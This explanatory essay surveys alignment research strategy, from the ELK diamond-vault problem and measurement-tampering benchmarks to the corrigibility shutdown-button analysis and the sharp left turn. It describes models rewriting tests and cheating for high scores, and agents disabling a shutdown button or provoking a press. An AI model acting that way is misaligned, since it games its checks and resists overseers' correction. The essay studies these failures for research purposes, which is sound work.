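# Simpler or harder questions first in AI alignment research, and how the framing of the problem shapes the answers

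## What is the full alignment problem, and what counts as a simpler version of it?

The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend or would endorse, including systems more capable than people. A small, familiar example of misalignment is a coding model that is asked to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead.

Some alignment researchers want to start with simpler versions of the problem and build up, while others think the hardest part has to come first. Much of this disagreement depends on what the full problem is and what a given simplification leaves out. The full problem is aligning AI systems much more capable than people, with no simplifying assumptions.

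### Why systems more capable than their overseers are the difficult case

Developers can correct a model today because people can judge what it did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, builds on this point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When a person can read a record of the model's work and tell whether something is wrong, the developer has ground truth, meaning a verdict reliable enough to train against. The developer can then fix the fault and check again. This process fails when a system is smarter than its overseers, because its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger adds a related worry about generalisation. A model can behave well for the wrong reasons where people can check it, then behave differently where they can't.

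That situation may not be far off. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, describes the field as still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His remark was already dated by November 2026, when Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, treated mathematics as work that AI had already automated and warned that agents better than the best humans at almost everything could come soon. There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against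 the strongest.

### Three approaches in brief

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to shape the behaviour of chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that score well. Paul Christiano, whose lectures the 2026 piece collects, is one of the inventors of the method, which helped make ChatGPT possible. Its weakness is that it rewards answers people rate highly, and those are the good answers only as long as the raters can tell good from bad. Christiano and Wiblin write that current training in general produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

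Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers hope these numbers will remain informative once the network's outward behaviour no longer is. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can do a better job of acting aligned during a test, but that it isn't clear whether it gets any better at not thinking about the test while doing so.

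Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent, rather than for a trained network. Typical questions are how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how unsure it should be about a mathematical claim it hasn't yet worked out.

### What would count as solving it

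Defining the full problem leaves open what a solution would have to achieve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives one of the more explicit answers in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where he sets out two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that act against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. Carlsmith calls achieving both goals "victory." He calls achieving Safety while giving up some of the main benefits "costly non-failure," and thinks people should accept it if they have to.

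To solve the alignment problem in Carlsmith's sense, people have to achieve victory (reach both goals), build superintelligent agents, and become able to safely draw out their main useful capabilities. Victory alone isn't enough, because people might get the benefits another way, for instance from AI systems with a narrower range of abilities. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, people have avoided the problem. If somebody builds them and stays safe but can't safely draw out those capabilities, they have handled the problem without solving it.

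This is a high bar, but it leaves out a lot. It doesn't require a method that keeps working up to the most powerful AI that physics allows, or one efficient enough to keep pace with reckless competitors. It also doesn't rule out a later loss of control or require AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith stops there because anyone who cleared the bar would have safe superintelligent help with whatever remained. His version of the full problem is therefore narrower than what some researchers mean by the term, and two people who disagree about whether a research question is "simplified" may be comparing it with different versions of the full problem.

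### Five ways to make the problem smaller

A simpler version is any problem researchers get from the full one by dropping a constraint, narrowing the case, working on one part, using a stand-in, or aiming for a weaker result. One example can illustrate all five. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the theoretical research group Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

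The AI uses one model to predict what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, given the current camera feed. People judge the predicted footage, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose footage they like. Some of these sequences are simple enough for the owner to follow, but many are not, and one of those may leave a fake on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The footage looks perfect either way, so the owner can't tell whether the diamond is safe or only looks safe. In the full version of the task, the AI is far more capable than the owner and nobody can follow its plans, but the owner still wants the actual diamond protected.

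Dropping a constraint gives what researchers call a relaxation. For example, an alignment researcher might ask how to build a safe agent if computing power were unlimited. For the vault, the obvious constraint to drop is the limit on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without any safeguard. They consider a proposal in which AI assistants do science on the owner's behalf until the owner understands what the vault's AI understands. They object that this education could take far more computation than training the vault's AI did, but that objection no longer applies if the limit is dropped.

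A bolder simplification changes the task from guarding diamonds to making them. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, poses the problem of describing a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This version removes the limits on computing power and the difficulty of putting complicated human values into a goal. It is still very hard, because the programmer has to connect "carbon atom" to whatever model of the world the machine arrives at, without knowing in advance what that model will look like. Researchers call this ontology identification.

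Researchers can also keep the constraints and narrow the case, as when a developer tests a method of oversight only on coding tasks short enough for a person to review. Christiano and colleagues narrow the vault problem in two ways. They consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, which excludes borderline cases where even a well-informed person would hesitate. And the simplest training method they examine uses situations in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. This second simplification removes much more of the problem, because the difficulty came from the gap between what the AI and the owner understand, and with a weak AI there is hardly any gap.

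Decomposition means working on one part of the problem. For example, one team might work on getting truthful reports out of a model while another works on training a second model to act on them. In the vault example, the part is honest reporting. The owner sets aside how to make the AI plan well or have good aims, and tries only to get the predicting model to report what it predicts. That would help a lot, because a model that correctly predicts the footage after a break-in must somehow take the break-in into account. If it would answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, the owner could reject the plan without understanding it.

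Even so, this part remains unsolved. Suppose the owner trains the model's answers on cases that people can judge with confidence. An honest reporter, which translates what the model has worked out into human terms, gets every answer right, but so does a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. They differ only when the footage fools people, and those cases can't be in the training data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*: no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Such training might still produce an honest agent, and the result doesn't cover methods that look inside the network.

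Researchers can also study a stand-in system. For instance, they can train a small model to misbehave and test whether their tools catch it. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a stand-in for the vault out of short Python programs. The vault is a list that at first contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code on it, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, or overwrite the function that prints the description. The task is to use a model that predicts the measurements to tell whether a diamond is really there when all three are positive.

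Four of their techniques beat the simple baselines. But the stand-in leaves out the superhuman AI. The researchers wrote the tampering tricks by hand, understand all of them, and can look up the right answer to score a technique. That makes the Python vault a proxy task, a measurable task on today's systems that researchers use to track progress toward a goal they can't yet test. Roger and colleagues call it the least realistic of their four datasets and warn that a technique may succeed on it by exploiting patterns that more realistic data wouldn't contain. Newer stand-ins have similar limits. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to keep a secret and tried to extract it, but they concede that an ordinary conversation of several turns might have revealed it anyway.

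Lastly, researchers can aim for a weaker result than the full problem requires, such as catching dangerous behaviour in time to shut a system down rather than building a system with no tendency toward it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 follow-up to the vault report, proposes a weaker result for the diamond. Researchers would start with cases where the diamond appeared on camera because it really was there, and explain, in terms of the model's internal computation, why the model predicts a steady picture of a diamond in those cases. When a new plan also leads to a steady picture, they would check whether the same explanation still holds. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the reason for it has changed, so the owner gets an alarm.

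In this version, the model doesn't have to tell the owner what happened. The alarm means only that something unusual lies behind the picture, and it might be harmless. The whole scheme depends on the notion of an "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center still hadn't adequately defined in 2022. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports experiments with a variety of detectors. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

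Researchers often combine these moves, so a project can simplify some aspects of the problem while holding solutions to a strict standard. Christiano and colleagues take one part of alignment and limit it to plain questions, but they reject any method if they can think of one plausible case where it fails. The Python vault is unrealistic in nearly every respect, but it allows quantitative measurement. The value of a simplification depends on whether it keeps the hard part, meaning the obstacle that would still defeat a proposed solution after everything else had been solved, and people disagree about what that obstacle is.

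### Which problem first, and which problem at all

Debates about method often confuse the question of which problem to work on first with the question of how to state the problem. Someone who has decided that the trouble with the vault is a model that doesn't report what it predicts can still choose the order of work, beginning with Python lists or with a superhuman planner. But the problem could also be stated differently. The trouble could be that the camera is too easy to fool, in which case the remedy is more sensors. Or perhaps the trouble is that the machine searches for plans nobody understands, in which case the owner should get a different machine.

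Christiano and colleagues consider all of these and settle on honest reporting. They expect extra sensors to fail against a sophisticated enough planner, and they worry that such machines will be so effective that somebody will build them regardless. A reader who finds that worry unconvincing might agree with them on every technical point and still reasonably work on something else.

The same thing happens with alignment as a whole. Carlsmith suspects that people often don't really know what the alignment problem is, and that vague versions of it add assumptions, such as that an aligned superintelligence must be trustworthy with any amount of power. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, from October 2026, blames recent AI misbehaviour on the crude scores that companies train their models to maximise, not on models being too advanced. As remedies, it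 favours scores that are harder to game and models that stick to one domain.

Many researchers expect to work up to the full problem through easier ones, because they can attempt an easier problem, fail and correct their approach. Others expect the easier problems to leave out what makes alignment hard, so years of progress on them could bring the full problem no closer to a solution.

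## Why start with a simpler version?

Researchers can attempt an easier problem now, and solving it sometimes helps them solve the harder one. George Pólya taught this as a general technique in *How to Solve It* (1945), a short guide to mathematical problem solving. He tells a reader who is stuck to look for an easier related problem, for example by keeping part of the original problem's condition and dropping the rest.

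One of Pólya's examples asks for a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other two sides. It is hard to see how to draw this directly, so Pólya drops one requirement and lets the fourth corner fall anywhere. This allows many squares of different sizes, all easy to draw. As the square grows, its fourth corner moves along a straight line. Where that line meets the third side is the fourth corner of the square the original problem asked for.

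### Relaxing an alignment problem

Alex Turner recommends the same approach to alignment researchers in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020). Turner suspects that newcomers often try to meet every requirement at once. They look for a method that gives the AI the right goal, requires no more resources than an unsafe method, and still works if the AI rewrites itself. When they can't think of one, they conclude that alignment research isn't for them.

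Turner's main example is from 2018, when Turner was trying to measure an AI's side effects so that a designer could penalise them. A robot penalised for every broken vase will try to stop people from breaking vases, but one penalised only for breakages that count as its own fault has a reason to pressure people into breaking them. After an hour at a whiteboard, Turner simplified the problem by assuming unlimited computing power, then a perfect model of the world, then a complete mathematical description of human preferences. The last assumption made it almost obvious that a harmful impact is one that reduces the ability to get what people want. Nobody has such a description, so Turner dropped that assumption and tried penalising the AI for shifts in its ability to achieve goals of every kind. This became a method called attainable utility preservation, which Turner says still has loopholes.

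Turner picked this success and admits to tidying it up in the telling, so it is weak evidence about how often the tactic works. Turner also says that the problem has to be well posed, which rules out "relaxing" the problem of free will, and that the simplified version has to keep some of the difficulty. One reader's comment on the post describes the skill as alternating between asking whether researchers could solve the problem if they assumed something and asking whether they can assume it.

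### What an unlimited computer wouldn't solve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used relaxation to choose its research topics, a method Nate Soares described in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), when the research team had three people. The team looked for problems it couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals. It then kept those that it could already study mathematically, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that people couldn't safely hand over to a machine.

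Soares illustrates the difference between two kinds of problem with an indestructible box. The box shows a picture, asks a question about it and scores the answer. Given unlimited computing power, researchers know how to write a program that would do very well. It would treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works, and throw out the guesses that don't fit what the box has done so far. Then it would give the answers that the remaining guesses predict will score highest, with more weight on simpler guesses. It never has to understand any of them. (The box has to be indestructible because the highest-scoring plan would otherwise probably be to break it open and change the score.)

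The diamond-making task is different because the environment doesn't provide a score for diamond. The program would have to identify diamond within its own guesses about the world, which brings back the unsolved problem of ontology identification. Soares thought most AI research was about making known solutions practical, while MIRI wanted to work on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, even in principle.

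Soares's favourite precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe worked out that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from any other.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it works backwards from the endings, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The list is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too long for any real computer. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, depended on further ideas,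 such as a way to skip lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

*Unbounded analysis*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, concludes more generally that someone who can't say how to solve a problem with an unlimited computer is confused about what the work consists of. Poe lacked the idea of searching through a tree of chess moves, and better machinery wouldn't have given him that idea.

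I would be easy to take too much from this argument.

People can build something that works without being able to state a solution, as developers do when they train networks to do things nobody could write as a program. Soares accepts this, and thinks neural network researchers could have gone a long way without knowing probability theory. But he worries about whether such systems can be trusted. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits it found used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would never have revealed this. Soares expects much more powerful searches to find much stranger solutions, and thinks developers will therefore need to understand why a system works as well as test it.

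A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply was that having a real computer makes it much easier to write a practical chess program, but Shannon's impractical program was still great progress over Poe. The objection is stronger now because researchers have very capable systems to experiment on.

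### Claims that someone can refute today

Working on a small problem also makes mistakes easier to find. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* addresses people who arrive with a single idea that is supposed to solve everything. It advises them to pick one subproblem and contribute something nonobvious about it, even if they don't solve it. They should state their claim so crisply that, if it is wrong, somebody else can "shoot it down today" instead of waiting twenty years to see what happens. Someone with a grand theory can still follow this advice by showing exactly how the theory handles one subproblem. (One commenter doubted that the field had divided the problem into the right parts to begin with.)

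*Unbounded analysis* gives an example of a claim that fails this test. A philosopher says that a chess program should choose the move with the most "ideal goodness", and represents this quantity with a Greek letter. The theory looks precise, but the philosopher can't use it to write the program because it doesn't define how to compute goodness. By contrast, Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a complete mathematical description of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximise a reward signal. When critics pointed out that such an agent would try to seize control of the signal, defenders couldn't reply that Hutter had meant something else.

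### The comparison with P versus NP

Some alignment researchers defend indirect work by comparing alignment to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of proof techniques can't settle this question, so complexity theorists have spent much of their time on restricted cases. In the 1980s, for example, they proved that circuits with only a few layers of logic gates need an enormous number of gates even to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

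The comparison supports starting with restricted cases, but it also shows that methods that succeed on them may not extend to the full problem. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved that the kind of argument behind those results can't work for general circuits if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. Their proof gave complexity theorists a reason to look for different methods. Alignment researchers rarely get such a clear signal, although the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues about honest reporting is one example.

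### A worked example: the shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied a relaxed problem that produced clear signals of this kind. They wanted to know how to build an agent that lets people correct it, which they call corrigibility. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of the goal if people switch it off or change it. The paper reduces correction to its crudest form, a shutdown button.

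Their agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it scores possible outcomes, weights each score by the outcome's probability and takes the action with the highest total. It acts once, sees whether the programmers press the button, and acts once more. The programmers have a utility function N, which covers normal work and may contain mistakes, and a utility function S, which rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues admit that assuming S is unrealistic, since safe shutdown is hard to define for an agent that is, for example, halfway through constructing a building.

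The task is to combine N and S into one utility function, U. An agent with this function should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. In all other respects, the agent should pursue N.

The obvious design scores outcomes by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from normal work and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. Its expected utility is 6. If disabling the button lowers the utility of normal work by 1, the agent expects 9 from disabling it, so it does. Raising the utility of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent now expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it makes sure that somebody presses it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

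Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a remedy called utility indifference. The agent gets a correction, f, that makes both cases equally attractive:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f, if somebody presses the button

f = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E is the utility the agent expects given that action and whether the button is pressed. In the first example f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as normal work. Leaving the button alone now gives the agent 10 and disabling it gives 9, so the agent leaves it alone. After a press, nothing the agent does can change f, so its best option is to shut down properly. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't sacrifice any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

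The same proof exposes a serious flaw. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop when the button is pressed would mean 0.1 units less normal work. If the agent skips this step and somebody presses the button, the machinery keeps running, and S falls from 2 to −998. If the agent does the step, it expects 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it skips the step, f becomes 10 − (−998) = 1,008, which cancels out the disaster, so the agent expects 10 in both cases. Because 10 is more than 9.9, the agent builds machinery that the button can't stop.

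A second flaw is that the agent can act as though it could prevent bad news by arranging its own shutdown afterward. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility without a press is 10, and f raises its utility after a press to 10 as well. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that the programmers press it.

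Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second flaw. The first is harder to remove, because they had asked for an agent that behaves exactly like a pure N-maximiser until someone presses the button, and a pure N-maximiser wouldn't give up 0.1 units to get obedient machinery. The two requirements both sound reasonable, but they conflict when written down this way.

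Later repairs had problems too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes one in which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 per cent. If an asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit Earth, this agent can commit to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, and then behave as though the chance of an impact had dropped to 25 per cent. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong took a different approach in 2016 and showed that some standard learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, this is because the algorithms either can't represent an interruption or are easy to modify so that they overlook it. A more general AI probably wouldn't overlook interruptions in this way.

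This is the best evidence here for starting with a simpler version. Researchers found each failure with a few lines of algebra, long before anyone had a dangerous agent to test. But they may not have been solving the right problem. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that corrigibility was supposed to come from something like intellectual humility, an AI's recognition that its own goals might be mistaken. Utility indifference removes one symptom of lacking that humility but does not give the AI the humility itself.

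### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known success came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*. The paper is about how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical claim it hasn't yet proved or disproved, such as that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and it gives an algorithm that meets this requirement. The algorithm's probabilities become consistent in the long run, and it learns to predict many mathematical facts well before it can prove them. For the distant digit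 of pi, it would settle on about 10 per cent for each possibility if no efficient strategy could find a pattern in the digits. Like Shannon's chess program, the algorithm solves the problem in principle but is far too slow to use.

### Did these results help align real systems?

A decade of work has made some progress on the relaxed version of the shutdown problem. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm had yet met all of the 2015 requirements in general, though a later variant called causal indifference does give agents a reason to avoid building successors that ignore the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal to meet four of the five requirements, and an extension for the remaining one, which concerns new agents. But developers shape today's models by training, without writing down a utility function, so a well-designed goal is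 useful to them only if they can also get a network to adopt it.

MIRI's leaders became pessimistic about the larger project. According to a description quoted in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment with its current cognitive ability, and would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

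Commenters discussed the value of agent foundations again in August 2026, in response to a retrospective by Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now works on agent foundations. One early contributor to the field, whose result was central to a paper on cooperation between computer programs, saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AIs that companies are now building. He or she called it an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy but didn't want to oversell it. Another commenter expected intelligence to be too complicated for theories like those in physics, and thought studying human intelligence would be more relevant.

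Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. The best theories are so simple that hardly anyone can imagine them in advance, which makes it hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't yet understand. Ngo conceded that some fields have stayed messy. The examples show that a simple theory of intelligence could exist, but they give little idea of how likely that is, because people remember the fields where such theories turned up. Newton could also check his theory against detailed records of planetary motion, whereas agent foundations has often lacked comparable data.

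Another participant in the discussion pointed to a less direct benefit, tracing the study of deception and hidden goals in trained models more to theoretical work on alignment than to machine learning. If that is right, the early theorists helped decide what people now test for, even though their algorithms are impractical. A second argued that the engineering often has to come first, as steam engines came long before thermodynamics. A third replied that James Watt's improved engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat, but agreed that the science of heat also owed a great deal to engines.

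## Why start with the hardest part?

Progress on the easy parts of a plan is worth little if the plan later fails on a part that nobody can solve. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short blog post on choosing what to research, describes a hypothetical alignment plan that requires solving three subproblems, A, B and C. A is manageable and gives quick feedback, so anyone working on it constantly feels they are making progress. But C may have no solution, in which case the time spent on A is lost.

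According to the post, starting with A makes sense if solving it would help with C or show whether C is feasible, but not if the reason is that C looks too hard. Turner's whiteboard session passes this test because Turner later went back and removed the most unrealistic assumption. A researcher who never returns to the dropped constraint has only switched to a different problem.

A story in Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026) shows how good a doomed plan can look when people build the easy half first. Carl Feynman recalled from childhood that people sometimes asked his father, the physicist Richard Feynman, whether a perpetual motion machine was a good investment. The inventors of one machine said it would draw heat from the air and run a generator. They had built half of it, and that half worked as far as they could test it. The Feynmans went through the plans and found that the unbuilt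 half included a "heat exchanger" that would take in warm refrigerant and cool air and put out hot refrigerant and cold air, which is impossible without outside power.

### The order of work as a calculation

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, gives more precise advice than "hardest first" in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project will work.

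In the simplest case, every part has to succeed and the team stops at the first failure. Let *p* be a part's chance of success and *c* its cost. If the team does A first, it always pays for A, but pays for C only if A succeeds:

expected cost, A first = c_A + p_A × c_C

expected cost, C first = c_C + p_C × c_A

Rearranging these shows that C should come first when

(1 − p_C) / c_C > (1 − p_A) / c_A

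The team should start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost. Sorting a longer list of parts by the same ratio gives the cheapest order.

As an invented example, suppose A takes 2 months and has a 90% chance of success, while C takes 6 months and has a 20% chance. The chance of failure divided by the months of work is 0.05 for A and about 0.13 for C. The project takes 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 months on average if the team starts with A, and 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4 if it starts with C. It has an 18% chance of success in either order. Starting with C leaves the team an extra month, on average, to try a different plan, because it tends to find out sooner that the first one has failed.

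A part that is very likely to fail doesn't always belong first. If C took 20 months, its ratio would drop to 0.04 and A should come first. That assumes the team learns whether C works only at the end. Steinhardt also considers failures that can show up at any point in the work, at a steady rate. In that case the parts are compared by −ln(p)/c, which is about 0.05 for A and 0.08 for the 20-month C, so C goes first again. Whether to start with a long, difficult problem therefore depends heavily on how early people can tell that an approach is failing.

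The rule no longer holds if solving A makes C enough easier. Suppose it shortens C from 6 months to 4. Starting with A then takes an expected 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 months, which is less than 6.4. Even shortening C to 4.8 months would be enough. People who start with simpler versions are hoping for this kind of saving.

De-risking, as Steinhardt calls it, is often better than either order. It means looking for a quick way to find out whether a part is feasible before trying to finish it. Suppose half a month of rough work on C would expose half of its possible failures. A team that does this first, and then continues with C and A, spends 4.5 months on average.

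All of this assumes that the parts are independent, that the team notices when a part has failed, and that a finished A has no value without C. Each of these assumptions is doubtful in alignment. It also describes one team working on one thing at a time.

### Is half a solution worth anything?

Commenters on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* argued about the last of these. One of them described a company that runs a booking app for childcare. It has to balance its marketing between parents and daycares, vet the daycares, and guarantee that every calendar is always available and up to date. Taken literally, the guarantee is impossible, because a computer system can't keep calendars both available and up to date when a network failure splits it in two. The company should work on the marketing and the vetting, and accept an occasional out-of-date calendar.

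The post's author replied that a business can earn money from partly solved problems, but an AI built with 90% of a solution to alignment would still kill everyone. The commenter considered this an open question, and suspected that they really disagreed about whether a single self-improving AI could take control of the future. If it couldn't, better tools for inspecting models would be useful even if nobody solved the hardest part. They might strengthen an imperfect solution, or help people find a plan that doesn't need C.

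With the invented numbers, a team that starts with A finishes it 90% of the time, but a team that starts with C, and gives up if C fails, finishes A only 18% of the time. If A has much value by itself, saving a month doesn't make up for the lower chance of finishing it. Carlsmith's "costly non-failure", which is safety without all the benefits, would be an example of a valuable partial success.

### Soares's case that most plans miss the hard bits

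In alignment, the best-known version of this argument is Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares thinks alignment is about as difficult as other scientific problems people have solved. He is pessimistic because so few researchers were working on what he sees as its central difficulty, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed".

Soares calls that centre the sharp left turn. He imagines a lab that trains an AI in video games and other simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals its operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The lab concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes good at things far outside its training, such as bioengineering, and its abilities carry over but its good behaviour doesn't.

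Soares expects this because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, so many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers wanted. Once the AI can work out that a shutdown would get in the way of its goals, its trained habit of accepting shutdown may not last. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection got our ancestors to pass on their genes by giving them hunger and a sex drive. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics, they didn't adopt the spread of their genes as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

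Soares then asks how each plan would survive such a turn. He writes most of the discussion as imaginary conversations with the people behind the plans, and warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them.

One plan, which Soares associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He says this skips the question of how to make an AI that stays truthful as its abilities grow. He argues that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI reliably pursue even a goal as simple as diamond, and that truthfulness is harder to define because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of translating the AI's ideas into human ones count as manipulation. The plan would work if somebody had already solved a harder version of the diamond problem.

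Soares also examines the proposal to elicit latent knowledge, the approach behind the diamond vault. As he describes it, developers train a second system to read what an AI knows. If the AI starts to consider deception, the second system reveals it and the developers train the tendency away. He thinks this assumes that an AI gains its abilities gradually through training. Humans gained most of theirs through culture, long after their genes had stopped changing much, and an AI might likewise learn things in ways its developers can't easily correct. Its concepts might also change faster than the second system could follow. Somebody who had learned to read images from an ape's visual cortex couldn't use that skill to read its descendants' thoughts about topology. A second system that did keep up would itself be extremely capable, so the developers would have to make sure it stayed honest. Christiano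 disputed this account of the proposal.

Some plans do pass Soares's test. He thinks John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions would deal with a big part of the problem if it succeeded, though he doubts it will. The idea is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to similar concepts, which would help people find a concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it. Soares would feel better about humanity's chances if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred unrelated long shots like this. He also supports interpretability research, but thinks its usual targets are too modest to let anyone reshape a mind after a sharp left turn.

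Wentworth similarly advises newcomers to identify the most important problems in the field and tackle them directly. He thinks researchers tend to look for clever ways around these problems, and he objects that when a workaround fails, the field is no closer to solving the hard part. A failed direct attack can at least show which constraint stopped it, and might even lead to a proof that the problem is impossible as stated.

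### Would anyone see the failure coming?

If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, alignment also violates the assumption that failures are visible. The imaginary lab passed every test it ran. He says people already have most of the advance evidence he expects, so he won't be reassured when language models do well on moral questions. He admits it is inconvenient that his view predicts so little warning. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn.

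Others predict instead that alignment will carry over further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out both cases. The optimists point out that it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. An AI could likewise learn people's preferences about things that no person can do yet.

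Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor analogy for training and suggests another. A designer gives people drives that suit life in Africa 100,000 years ago, goes away, and comes back to find ice cream, video games and contraception. People still have the drives, but they act on them in ways the designer would have struggled to predict. The important factor in this analogy is how long the designer stays away. If people review each discovery an AI makes, they can give feedback on the options it opens up. If the AI keeps learning and inventing alone, its training covers less and less of what it could do. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, partly out of doubt that people will keep reviewing every step.

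Experiments on current models give mixed results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating on tasks and other faults. Models trained on good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved in unrelated areas. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from three months earlier, describes a method whose effects didn't last. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and another on documents about AIs choosing badly. The copies differed on questions resembling those documents, but on average they behaved alike when working as agents.

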